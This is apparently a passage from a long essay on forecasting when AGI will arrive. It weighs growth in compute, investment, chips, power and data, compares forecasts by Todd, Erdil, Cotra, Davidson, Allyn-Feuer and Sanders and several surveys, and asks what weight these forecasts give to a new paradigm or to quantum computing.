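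Now take a forecaster who puts 80% on AGI arriving somewhere in the next 12 orders of magnitude, spread evenly, and 20% on its needing something else. Each order of magnitude is worth 6.7%. If investment grows until the end of 2030 and then stays flat, the 80% divides as follows:

2027 to 2030: 4 years × 1 order × 6.7% = 27%

2031 to 2035: 5 years × 0.65 orders × 6.7% = 22%

after 2035: the remaining 4.75 orders × 6.7% = 32%

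If the "something else" also takes until after 2035, the total for AGI arriving that late is about 52%. The hazard rate, or the chance that AGI arrives in a given year if it has not already, falls from 8.3% in 2030 to 5.9% in 2031.

These inputs are assumptions, and nobody has measured how many orders of magnitude away AGI is. Each of the other rows below changes one of them:

| Assumption | By end of 2030 | 2031–2035 | After 2035, including the 20% |
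|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 27% | 22% | 52% |
| Investment keeps growing after 2030 | 27% | 33% | 40% |
| Algorithms also slow down after 2030 | 27% | 10% | 63% |
| AGI lies within 8 orders, not 12 | 40% | 33% | 27% |

The guess about how far away AGI is matters even more than the slowdown. But the slowdown affects how strongly a late arrival would suggest that AGI needed a new paradigm. If investment keeps growing, half of the probability that AGI arrives after 2035 comes from that possibility. If investment and algorithmic progress both slow, less than a third does.

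The row with slower algorithms follows an argument by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, and experiments take computing power. If computing power is the only input that matters, algorithms must improve more slowly when its growth slows. The length of task that AI can complete then follows the rule

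future growth = past growth × (future compute growth / past compute growth)

with growth measured in orders of magnitude. Going from 3.75 times a year (1.5 × 2.5) to 1.5 times cuts compute growth to about 31% of its former rate. Effective compute would then grow by about 0.3 orders a year, and the forecaster's 12 orders would last until the 2050s.

Whitfill and colleagues applied their rule to OpenAI's own spending forecasts, in which growth slows from about 2028. For tasks that take a person a month, AI would reach a 50% success rate in 2033, instead of 2029 as the simple trend suggests, and an 80% success rate seven years later than on that trend. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them has to happen in the slow years, so a slowdown would delay AGI most under a demanding definition.

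Their evidence is limited. In two families of models, they found that task length rose with training compute at roughly the same rate, though it levelled off somewhat among the largest models. They also assumed that automated researchers could not improve algorithms quickly without more chips.

### How fast computing power is growing

The leading AI companies have been expanding their computing power faster than the industry that supplies it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year through 2025, while the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. Epoch AI has since reported that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. It has found some signs of further slowing, but they are not statistically significant.

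OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15% to 20% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. If they started with 20% and quadrupled their computing power each year while the world's total tripled, they would have about 80% of that total within five years. After that, their computing power could hardly grow faster than the world's supply.

Longer training runs have also contributed, and they may reach their limit sooner. Epoch AI's *Longest training run* finds that the time developers spend training a frontier model has grown about 1.4 times a year, which accounts for roughly a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, and on current trends developers would reach that length around 2027. If training time then stopped growing, growth in training compute would fall from four times a year to 2.9 times unless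 developers added chips faster.

### Whether the money will last

The largest cloud companies will spend nearly $700 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). With other companies included, Epoch AI expects annual spending to approach $1 trillion, almost 1% of world output. The cloud companies have been increasing their spending by about 70% a year. If the industry spent $1 trillion in 2027 and its spending grew at that rate, it would spend about $4.9 trillion in 2030. If its spending instead grew 2.5-fold each year, it would spend nearly $16 trillion in 2030.

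The leading AI companies' spending could still grow by close to 2.5 times a year until 2030. Four years of 70% growth would multiply the industry's spending by about 8. If these companies' share of that spending also rose from a fifth to four fifths, their own spending would multiply by another 4, for a total of about 33. That is not far short of the 39 that four years at 2.5 would require. But both increases would have to happen, and the companies' share could not quadruple again afterward.

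Lenders seem willing to finance AI computing for now. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind new infrastructure for Anthropic, which had annualized revenue of less than $9 billion when it announced the programme. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, agreed to cover most of the possible losses on $30 billion of this debt. Investors lent another $4.5 billion without that protection, at 8.5% interest compared with 5.75% on most of the protected debt. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth in computing power. That seems right, but if revenue disappointed, AI companies, their suppliers and their lenders would all come under financial strain at once, and spending could fall sharply rather than level off.

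Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, argues that exponential growth in computing power, investment and energy will probably continue to 2030. Another Epoch AI publication, *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, predicts a slowdown soon, because larger projects take longer to build and investors will want returns before funding the next one. Both could be right, since computing power that doubles every year is still growing exponentially, but much more slowly than if it quadrupled.

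### Electricity, chips and data

In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* considered four limits on growth, which were power, chip production, data, and the unavoidable delays within a training run. It projected that power would run short first, followed by chips. OpenAI's data centre capacity has nevertheless grown from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025, and its internal forecast for 2027 is in the low double digits. If it had 12 gigawatts at the end of 2027 and doubled that every year, it would have 96 by the end of 2030. For comparison, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimated that all the AI chips in its worldwide count at the time, more than 15 million H100-equivalents, drew just over 10 gigawatts, excluding servers and cooling.

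Chips are already scarce. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that demand for AI output is growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce it is growing only three- to fourfold. The price of renting a GPU rose about 30% in early 2026. Memory now makes up nearly two thirds of the cost of an AI chip's components, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

This fits Dettmers's warning that memory would hold chips back, but manufacturers are making progress on memory. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while its capacity for raw 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6 times. The agent measure also accounts for memory and communication between chips, so it is probably closer to what users get.

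It is harder to predict when training data might run short. *Slowdown After 2028* argues that this decade's pretraining is using up the supply of natural text. By a common rule of thumb, the best amount of training data grows with the square root of training compute, so a hundredfold increase in compute requires ten times as much text. Starting from the 30 trillion tokens that LeCun gives as typical, that would be 300 trillion. Models can generate extra data most reliably in fields such as mathematics, where a program can check the answers, so a shortage of natural text would do more harm in open-ended work.

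### AGI by 2030 or a slowdown

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, argued in 2025 that limits like these make the years around 2030 unusually important. He expected computing power and the number of AI researchers to keep growing fast until at least 2028, then run into limits between 2028 and 2032. He thought TSMC, which makes the leading AI chips, could comfortably produce five times as many by using capacity then devoted to phones, but that producing fifty times as many would be a huge challenge. He also expected a shortage of researchers, because each discovery makes the next one harder and OpenAI could not keep growing as it did between 2021 and 2025, from about 300 employees to 3,000.

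Todd concluded that developers would either build AI capable of transforming the economy by around 2030 or see progress slow substantially. He gave the two outcomes roughly even odds, though he said his estimate varied from day to day between 30% and 80%.

Todd added that slower growth would also make researchers less likely to discover a new paradigm, presumably because they would have fewer chips for experiments. Alexander's version of Lindy's law is based only on calendar years, so if Todd is right, it would overestimate the chance of a breakthrough in the 2030s.

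It is less clear how much progress would slow. Todd calculated that a leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take over 14 years instead of 2.5 if computing power and algorithmic efficiency grew by 50% a year instead of tripling. But if each grew by 50%, effective compute would grow 2.25-fold a year and the leap would take about seven years. The 14-year figure is consistent only with combined growth of 50% a year. In the worked example, the five years after 2030 still have 22% of the probability, compared with 27% for the four years before. Todd also allows for intermediate cases in which AGI is delayed until the early 2030s.

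The main way to avoid a slowdown is for AI to enlarge the economy that pays for it. *AI in 2040*, an Epoch AI podcast with two of the organisation's staff, discusses economic growth of 10% a year by 2035. That would be extraordinary, but it would add little to investment growth once AI's share of the economy stopped rising. Investment growth of 10% would raise the growth of effective compute from 4.5 to 4.95 times a year, or from 0.65 to 0.69 orders of magnitude. To keep up the present pace, AI would have to speed up the economy or its own research much more than that. AI that could do so would probably be close to AGI already, so a slowdown is most likely if AGI is still some way off.

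### Erdil's case for decades

Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, also expected growth to slow, but he did not think AGI was most likely to arrive before the slowdown. *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil 2025) gives a median of about 20 years for the full automation of remote work, or roughly 2045, and a 30% chance that it happens within ten years. In an earlier discussion, *AI Timelines*, his median for automating 99% of remote jobs was 40 years.

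Erdil began with revenue. Jobs that people can do from home pay roughly $20 trillion a year worldwide, so AI that replaced those workers might earn about that much. Nvidia's revenue would reach that level in seven or eight years if it kept growing at its long-run rate, but such growth rarely lasts. Internet companies' revenue doubled every year in the 1990s, then its growth slowed about tenfold. Erdil therefore assumed that the growth rate would fall by about 30% with each doubling. If the first doubling takes a year, seven doublings take seven years at a constant rate, but 26 years if each takes 1/0.7 times as long as the one before.

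His other argument concerns the chips needed to run AI. He expected that AI would at first need at least as much computation as the people it replaced, and he used Carlsmith's central estimate of 10^15 FLOP per second for each brain. By that measure, the 20 million H100-equivalents that manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025 match the computation of 20 million brains, or about one for every 400 people alive. If the stock kept tripling every year, it would match all human brains in 2031. If it tripled each year through 2027 and then grew 1.5 times a year, it would match them in 2037.

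Both dates are well before 2045, so Erdil's median depends on growth slowing even more, or on AI needing more computation than brains do. He expects AI to become slower and more expensive as it takes on longer and messier tasks, and he might well be right that it will need more computation than brains do.

Recent evidence weakens one of Erdil's supporting observations, that revenue per chip had stayed flat since ChatGPT at about $10,000 a year per H100-equivalent. He saw no reason to expect a dramatic increase before AI automated the economy. Anthropic's annualized revenue then rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion by May 2026. If its computing power was growing fourfold a year, it less than doubled in those five months, so revenue per chip nearly tripled. This is one company over a short period, but if the trend continued, AI companies could pay for more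 of their own growth than Erdil expected.

He expects AI to speed up economic growth, but only after it has automated much of the economy, because he thinks progress needs more chips and real-world data as well as more research. He gave only about a 10% chance that, within a decade, algorithmic progress would speed up tenfold for at least a few months while the stock of chips no more than doubled. If he is right, the hazard rate could rise in the late 2030s and 2040s, when Todd would expect it to be low.

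## How forecasts weigh an unproven paradigm against scaling

Todd and Erdil both argued from trends in chips, money and research staff. Nobody can extrapolate a trend for a method that doesn't exist yet, so a forecaster who thinks AGI may need one has to estimate its probability some other way. Some have simply chosen a number, while others have derived one from the computing power AGI might require or from the history of research. Most surveys avoid the problem by asking only when AGI will arrive, not what will bring it about.

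### Weights chosen by judgement

The 2020 LessWrong thread to which Dettmers contributed is one of the few places where people published separate weights for scaling and for a new paradigm. Ben Pace, one of its organisers, divided the future like this:

| Scenario | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Current work leads directly to AGI | by 2035 | 20% |
| Major bottlenecks, new insights, engineering on the scale of the Manhattan Project | 2035–2070 | 55% |
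| AGI takes longer still | 2070–2100 | 10% |
| People hold off, or a catastrophe stops research | after 2100 | 15% |

This puts 80% of the probability after 2035. In his first attempt, Pace gave only 10% to the current paradigm and 30% to a stable world in which nobody could build AGI alone. Another participant thought the 30% was far too optimistic, and in the revised version Pace doubled the weight on the current paradigm to 20%. Pace at least published his estimate, but it is a rough guess, since it doubled after one exchange of comments.

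Pace also tied each scenario to a period, which leaves no room for the view that AGI needs a new insight that will come in 2029. If a third of his 55% belonged before 2035, the share after 2035 would fall from 80% to 62%. The organisers' summary, *Reflections on AI Timelines Forecasting Thread*, has the same problem because it dates AGI from the current paradigm to 2023–2033 and AGI from a paradigm shift to 2035–2060, using the median start and end dates that participants gave. Chollet, who wants a different approach and expects AGI in about 2030, would fit neither category.

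Ethan Perez started from the narrower claim that existing methods would produce AGI. He thought three stages of development would have to work, with probabilities of 3/4, 2/3 and 1/2, which multiply to 1/4. Although each probability was at least 1/2, this left three quarters of the total for everything else. He meant to spread much of that remainder evenly over the years to 2100, but the forecasting tool smoothed his curve and gave it a downward slope he hadn't intended. He later admitted that stopping at 2100 was a bit arbitrary too. He had thought least about the late years, where an unproven paradigm gets most of its weight.

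To improve that part, Perez borrowed from a participant called datscilly, who had applied Lindy's law to the whole field of AI. The field was 64 years old in 2020, counting from the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, so the rule gives a 25% chance of AGI by 2041, 50% by 2084 and 75% by 2212. Alexander used the same rule to get a 50% chance of another transformer-sized shift by the end of 2035. If the count starts in 1956 instead, the rule gives an 11% chance that AGI itself arrives between now and then.

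Using datscilly's distribution for the later years moved Perez's median from 2046 to 2040. He suspected, with good reason, that this counted some possibilities twice. He had already given 25% of his probability to existing methods, but datscilly's estimate covered AGI by any route, including those. To avoid this, a forecaster has to estimate when AGI would arrive if existing methods failed, which is much harder.

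Another participant counted breakthroughs, using a list by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The participant judged that researchers had achieved efficient search in the 1980s and image recognition by 2015, and would achieve language comprehension by 2025. Three items would then remain: learning that builds on earlier learning, discovering new kinds of action, and managing one's own mental activity. The first three had taken about six decades. If progress was now twice as fast, the rest would take three decades, so he put much of his probability around 2050. This estimate is weak because the items may differ greatly in difficulty. Reasoning models, which arrived in 2024, arguably manage their own mental activity to some extent.

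The organisers combined the 14 forecasts, giving more weight to those whose comments had received more votes. About 70% of the probability fell after 2036. The combined median was June 2047, but the single most likely date was November 2033. The gap between these two dates makes sense for a group in which some people expect scaling to work soon and others think it will take something else. However, the participants used different definitions of AGI, and votes for a comment reflect its popularity as much as its accuracy.

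A LessWrong poll in November 2020 asked respondents how likely AGI was to come from deep learning with small variations, from one to three more insights on a similar level to deep learning, or from more than three. It also separated two reasons scaling might end before AGI: developers might be unable to scale further, or further scaling might stop improving the models. Few later surveys have drawn this distinction.

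It was hard to decide what counts as an insight as large as deep learning. One reader suggested that a successor to backpropagation could be one, but ranked learning from several senses at once, without labels, lower. By that standard, AGI built on LeCun's methods might count as deep learning with small variations. Another reader was surprised that so many respondents expected to need more insights of this size, and wondered whether they thought deep learning was a minor advance.

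### A missing idea as a shortage of computing power

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, built the most influential model of AI timelines. Her target was transformative AI, meaning software with at least as large an effect on the world as the Industrial Revolution. Cotra (2020), in *Draft report on AI timelines*, invited comments on a method that compares two quantities. One is the training compute that such a system would require, which is uncertain and falls as algorithms improve. The other is the largest training run that anyone could afford, which grows over time. In outline,

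P(transformative AI by a given year) = P(compute required ≤ compute affordable in that year)

She estimated a probability of about 8% by 2030, 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The remaining 22% covers cases where the requirements are too high for anyone to meet this century.

People who doubt scaling can use the same model by assuming a higher requirement. One commenter on the draft recommended this to anyone who thinks the bottleneck is data rather than computing power. Such a forecaster would put a lot of probability on very high requirements, then replace the usual improvement of about one order of magnitude a decade with their own estimate of how fast data collection will improve.

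This works for gradual improvement, but a breakthrough may be sudden. Suppose, for illustration, that the compute requirement is equally likely to fall in any of the next 20 orders of magnitude, a 5% chance for each. If affordable compute grows by two orders a decade and better algorithms contribute one more, the probability of having enough compute rises by 15 points a decade. A new learning method that cut the requirement by five orders would add up to 25 points as soon as it worked. A forecaster who expects such a method at some unknown date can average it into the trend, but the resulting probabilities will be too high before the discovery and too low after it.

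Cotra was aware of this gap. Rose Hadshar, who summarised a 2022 forecasting tournament with the Forecasting Research Institute, quotes her as expecting the model's probabilities to be too low in the long term, for example by 2075, because researchers would probably have found "an entirely different path" by then. Cotra expected them to be too high in the very short term, since datasets, testing or regulation could hold AI back even if the compute was affordable. For the period 10 to 50 years ahead (2030 to 2070), she didn't know which error would be larger, so she used the model's output without adjusting it for an unproven path.

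In 2022 Cotra moved her median forecast from about 2050 to 2040. Sarma and colleagues attribute this and later revisions of such models to faster growth in computing power and better algorithms than she had assumed. They report that newer trend data give central estimates of around 2030. These revisions shorten the timeline for the path she modelled but provide no new evidence about the one she left out.

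Her results also depend heavily on economic assumptions. For the 2022 tournament, the institute kept her distribution of required compute but replaced some of her other inputs with predictions from superforecasters, people with good records on shorter-term questions. This lowered the probability of AGI by 2050 from 46% to about 20%, and none of the drop came from doubts about whether enough computing power would produce it.

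### A prior from the history of research

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, tried to set aside the details of AI. He asked what someone should believe about AGI timelines if they had been isolated since 1956 and knew only how much effort had gone into AI and that nobody had built AGI. He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

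The method treats each year of research as a trial that might succeed. If the chance of success in the first year was 1/X, then after n years of failure the chance in the next year is

1 / (X + n)

and the chance of m further years without AGI is

(X + n − 1) / (X + n + m − 1)

Davidson began with Laplace's rule of succession, an 18th-century formula for estimating the chance of an event from its record so far. It amounts to setting X at 2. After 64 years without AGI, the chance of another 16 is 65/81, which leaves a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. But X = 2 means that a person in 1956 should have seen a 50% chance of AGI within a year, which Davidson considered implausibly high.

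Lindy's law also gives 20%, since 16/(64 + 16) is a fifth, and it has a similar fault. One year after the Dartmouth workshop, it would have given even odds of AGI within another year. One year after the transformer, Alexander's version would have given even odds of an equally large shift by 2019. The rule gives sensible answers only when the starting point is well in the past, so its answers for recent shifts, such as the chains of reasoning of 2024, are the least reliable.

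To choose a better value of X, Davidson looked at how often comparable efforts succeed, such as attempts by serious scientific fields to build an ambitious but feasible technology. He chose a range of 100 to 1,000, with a central value of 300. At 300, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 1 − 363/379, or about 4%. After 64 years of failure, the annual chance has fallen only from 1/300 to 1/364. The failure to build AGI so far is therefore weak evidence that it is far away, and anyone who gives it much less than a 5% chance by 2036 must have started out very pessimistic.

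Effort in AI has grown quickly, so Davidson also counted trials by the growth in research work and in computing power instead of by years:

| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| Growth in researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| Growth in computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% |
| Overall chance of AGI by 2036 | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| Overall chance of AGI by 2100 | 5% | 20% | 35% |

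The overall figures also include some initial weight on AGI being impossible (10% in the central case) and, in some cases, extra weight on AI research having properly begun only in 2000. Davidson said he chose these weights by intuition.

This method gives no separate weight to an unproven paradigm. Each trial is another chance of success whatever the researchers are working on, so the 8% covers transformers, quantum computers and ideas nobody has had yet. This is an advantage for someone who distrusts all specific stories about AGI, but the method does not distinguish a field that is close to success from one on the wrong track. The isolated person has never heard of language models, and Davidson intended the result as a starting point for people to update with other evidence. But one team in the 2022 tournament listed his figures next to an expert survey and Cotra's model, as if all three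 were forecasts of the same kind.

### Multiplying the steps

Another approach is to list everything that must happen and multiply the probabilities. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) uses this method. Ari Allyn-Feuer, who directed AI products at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders, a research engineer at OpenAI, wrote it for an Open Philanthropy contest. They used a demanding definition of transformative AGI, under which AI must be able to do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, for less than $25 an hour, and must be in use on a large scale.

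| Step, assuming the earlier ones succeed | Probability by 2043 |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| They find a way for AI to learn faster than people | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% |
| Cheap, capable robots become available | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows enormously | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail the effort | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
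| War does not derail the effort | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% |
| A severe depression does not derail it | 95% |
| All ten | 0.4% |

Other obstacles in this list lower the forecast more than the missing idea does. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave the first two steps together a 24% chance, which is roughly their estimate of the chance that capable enough software will exist by 2043 at any price. Most of the later reduction comes from cost, robots and mass production, and much of that reduction does not apply to AGI defined as AI that performs most cognitive work.

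The cost estimate also depends on how much computation the brain does. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put this at 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP per second, close to Dettmers's estimate. If AI needed no more than Carlsmith's central estimate, which one H100 can match, the cost step would be close to certain, and the overall probability would rise sixfold to 2.5%, which is still very low.

A common objection to such lists is that the steps tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the world is favourable to AI, in which case each of ten steps has a 90% chance of success, and an 80% chance that it isn't, in which case each step has a 50% chance. Each step then has an average chance of 58%. Multiplying ten of these together gives 0.4%, the same as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's result. But the real chance that all ten succeed is 7%, because most of the cases where they all succeed occur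 in the favourable world.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated this objection and replied that each of their probabilities already assumes the earlier steps have succeeded. This is the right remedy, since in the example the tenth step has an 89% chance after nine successes, rather than 58%, and using such figures throughout would give the correct 7%. They also adjusted the result downward in places, arguing that a world close to AGI would face more risk of war and regulation. It is hard to judge whether they raised their probabilities enough to reflect earlier successes. An AI that can learn any job faster than a person should greatly help design robots and chip factories, so 60% and 46% seem low for a world that already has such an AI.

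The other objection is that a list can leave out alternative routes. Davidson tested models in which AGI requires several separate achievements, and found that this requirement lowered the probability mainly in the early decades of research. The figures for 2036 were similar to those from models without it, because the models leave open how many of the achievements are already complete. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders said they had kept their steps general enough to cover any algorithm, but they assumed that AGI before 2043 would almost certainly run on transistors.

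### Extrapolating the length of tasks

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, takes almost the opposite approach. Its model, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues updated in December 2025, forecasts when AI will match or exceed the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks, a higher target for cognitive work than most definitions of AGI set. Forecasts of this kind draw on METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete and on the expectation that AI will speed up AI research. Sarma and colleagues describe *AI 2027* as the most detailed public account of the scaling maximalists' position.

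A simple extrapolation shows why this approach gives so little weight to the possibility that AGI needs a new paradigm. METR's 50% time horizon had reached at least 16 hours by spring 2026. Suppose AGI required a horizon of 200,000 hours, or about a hundred years of one person's work. That is 12,500 times longer, or 13.6 doublings. AI would reach it in early 2034 at the long-run rate of one doubling every seven months, and in about five years at the rate the AI Futures group was using in April 2026, one doubling every 4 to 4.5 months. AI would therefore reach even a target this demanding before 2035, as long as the trend continues.

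This method gives a late date only if the forecaster assumes that the trend will slow, and past data cannot show whether it will. Sarma and colleagues say that extrapolation in general cannot predict breakthroughs or plateaus. If frozen parameters limit what AI can learn on a long project, as Karpathy suspects, the first sign might be a time horizon that stops growing at a few weeks or months. Until then, the trend would look the same whether or not such a limit existed.

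### What surveys ask

As evidence for a new paradigm, people most often cite a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), in which 76% of respondents doubted that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI. A panel of 24 researchers worked on the project between summer 2024 and spring 2025, according to AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025).

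The sample leans heavily towards universities. According to AAAI (2025), 67% of respondents worked in academia and 19% in companies, and about a fifth were students. Respondents also chose which of the 17 topics to answer questions about. Only 31% chose embodied AI, and according to that chapter, this may bias the results. TechSpot applied the 76% to all 475 researchers, but if a similar share answered the questions on AGI, the figure would represent about 112 people out of 147. The timing also matters, because many respondents may have answered before seeing much of the first reasoning models.

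Francesca Rossi, who chaired the panel, shares the majority's doubts. *Beyond big models*, Brodsky's article for IBM, where Rossi works, reports her view that AGI, if it ever comes, will combine neural networks with structured reasoning, much as Marcus proposes. She pointed out that some models could solve Olympiad problems at gold-medal level yet fail at arithmetic a schoolchild could do. She is arguing for a particular kind of breakthrough, but neither her comments nor the 76% figure includes a date for one.

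The surveys that do ask for dates don't tie them to how AI will get there. In AI Impacts' surveys of researchers, the median forecast for high-level machine intelligence was 2060 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in December 2024. At least half of the probability in the latest round therefore falls after 2035. The median forecast also went from 38 years away to 24 and then 18. Sarma and colleagues mention an older finding, from a limited set of predictions, that forecasters tend to put AGI 15 to 25 years away no matter when they make the forecast. The two latest rounds fit this pattern, so they may partly reflect habit.

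Participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament had four months to discuss their forecasts. One question was when "advanced AI" would arrive, meaning a single system that could pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer expert questions in many fields, solve interview-level programming problems, and learn a difficult Atari game in 100 hours of play. Hadshar reports that the median superforecaster expected it in 2060, with a 90% range from 2035 to 2120, which implies a 5% chance that it arrives by 2035. The experts' median was 2046, with a range from 2029 to 2097. The forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

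The tournament also shows how much the definition of AGI matters. Superforecasters gave a 20.5% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists. In a survey afterwards, they gave a lower chance, 13%, of AGI by 2070, despite the extra twenty years, when it meant cheap AI that could fully replace human labour, or an equally profound transformation.

The forecast on Metaculus, a website that combines predictions from the public, has moved the most. Its median date for AGI was about 2070 in 2020, 2040 in October 2022 and about 2033 in early 2026. On 26 July 2026, the site's list of questions showed October 2032. To count as AGI in this forecast, a system must pass a set of concrete tests. Sarma and colleagues think this is a lower bar than many definitions of AGI set, and that it probably makes the dates earlier than those in expert surveys.

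| Forecast | Probability after 2035 | Weight on a new paradigm |
|---|---|---|
| Pace, 2020 | 80% | 55% for bottlenecks and new insights |
| LessWrong thread combined, 2020 | about 70% (after 2036) | Not stated |
| Davidson, 2021 | 92% (after 2036) | Not separated |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 95% | Arguments only |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023 | over 99% | 40% that the algorithms are still missing in 2043 |
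| AAAI survey, 2024–25 | No date | 76% doubt that scaling is enough |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | at least half | Not asked |
| Forecasting Research Institute's panel, spring 2026 | over 80% | Not asked |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | under half | Not asked |

The two most recent entries differ by at least 30 points, partly because the institute uses a stricter definition. Neither number measures how much of the probability of a late arrival comes from people who expect a paradigm shift.

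### Forecasts that name quantum computing

Apart from Dettmers's, hardly any of these forecasts mention quantum computing, and the main survey questions on scaling and dates leave it out.

Dettmers treated quantum computers as a requirement, but several teams in the 2022 tournament described them in their written arguments as a possible extra source of computing power. One wrote that "advances in quantum computing might radically shift the computational power available for training." Another thought quantum computing could "supercharge AI applications", citing a Chinese machine's demonstration in 2020. A third team suggested that optical neural networks might suddenly lower the cost of training. These were all reasons to expect powerful AI sooner, because the new hardware would add to the growth in computing power. The arguments for later dates were about ideas, such as one team's opinion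 that something better than deep learning would be necessary.

None of the teams quoted in the summary named an algorithm that would let a quantum computer train a neural network faster, or gave a separate probability for that possibility. Quantum computing can therefore make a forecast earlier or later, depending on whether the forecaster thinks ordinary chips would be enough without it.

Only Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave both a number and reasons. They put the chance that any new computing technology, such as quantum, optical or DNA computing, would replace the transistor at global scale in time for AGI by 2043 at under 1%. They gave a 20% chance that by about 2035 someone would invent a mass-producible device that beat the transistor on both cost and energy per operation. The factories, software and AI methods would then have to follow within eight years.

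Sanders had studied possible successors to the transistor for his doctorate, and the historical evidence supports him. New chip technologies have usually taken more than a decade to reach mass production, and no rival had replaced the transistor in 60 years. Chip experts also predicted that quantum computing would not advance fast enough to challenge the transistor by 2047. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also noted that shares in the quantum companies D-Wave and Rigetti had lost 95% of their value, leaving each company worth about $60 million in April 2023. This is weaker evidence, because a small company's share price can change a lot in a year.

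Their standard of cost per arithmetic operation also suits quantum computers badly, since any advantage would come from needing far fewer operations.

Most forecasters leave quantum computing out without giving a reason, but the omission probably has little effect on their accuracy. Suppose there is a 5% chance that AGI requires a large quantum computer, a 40% chance that a powerful enough machine exists by the end of 2035, and a 10% chance that someone has by then found a learning algorithm that makes good use of it. Multiplying these gives a 0.2% chance of AGI by that route before 2036. The 5% and 10% are guesses, and the 40% comes from the experts' estimates for a code-breaking machine, which is probably too small for AGI. The other 4.8 percentage points cover the cases where AGI arrives after 2035 or never. A forecaster who has already set aside a reasonable share for "AGI needs something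 else" has included those cases without mentioning quantum computers.
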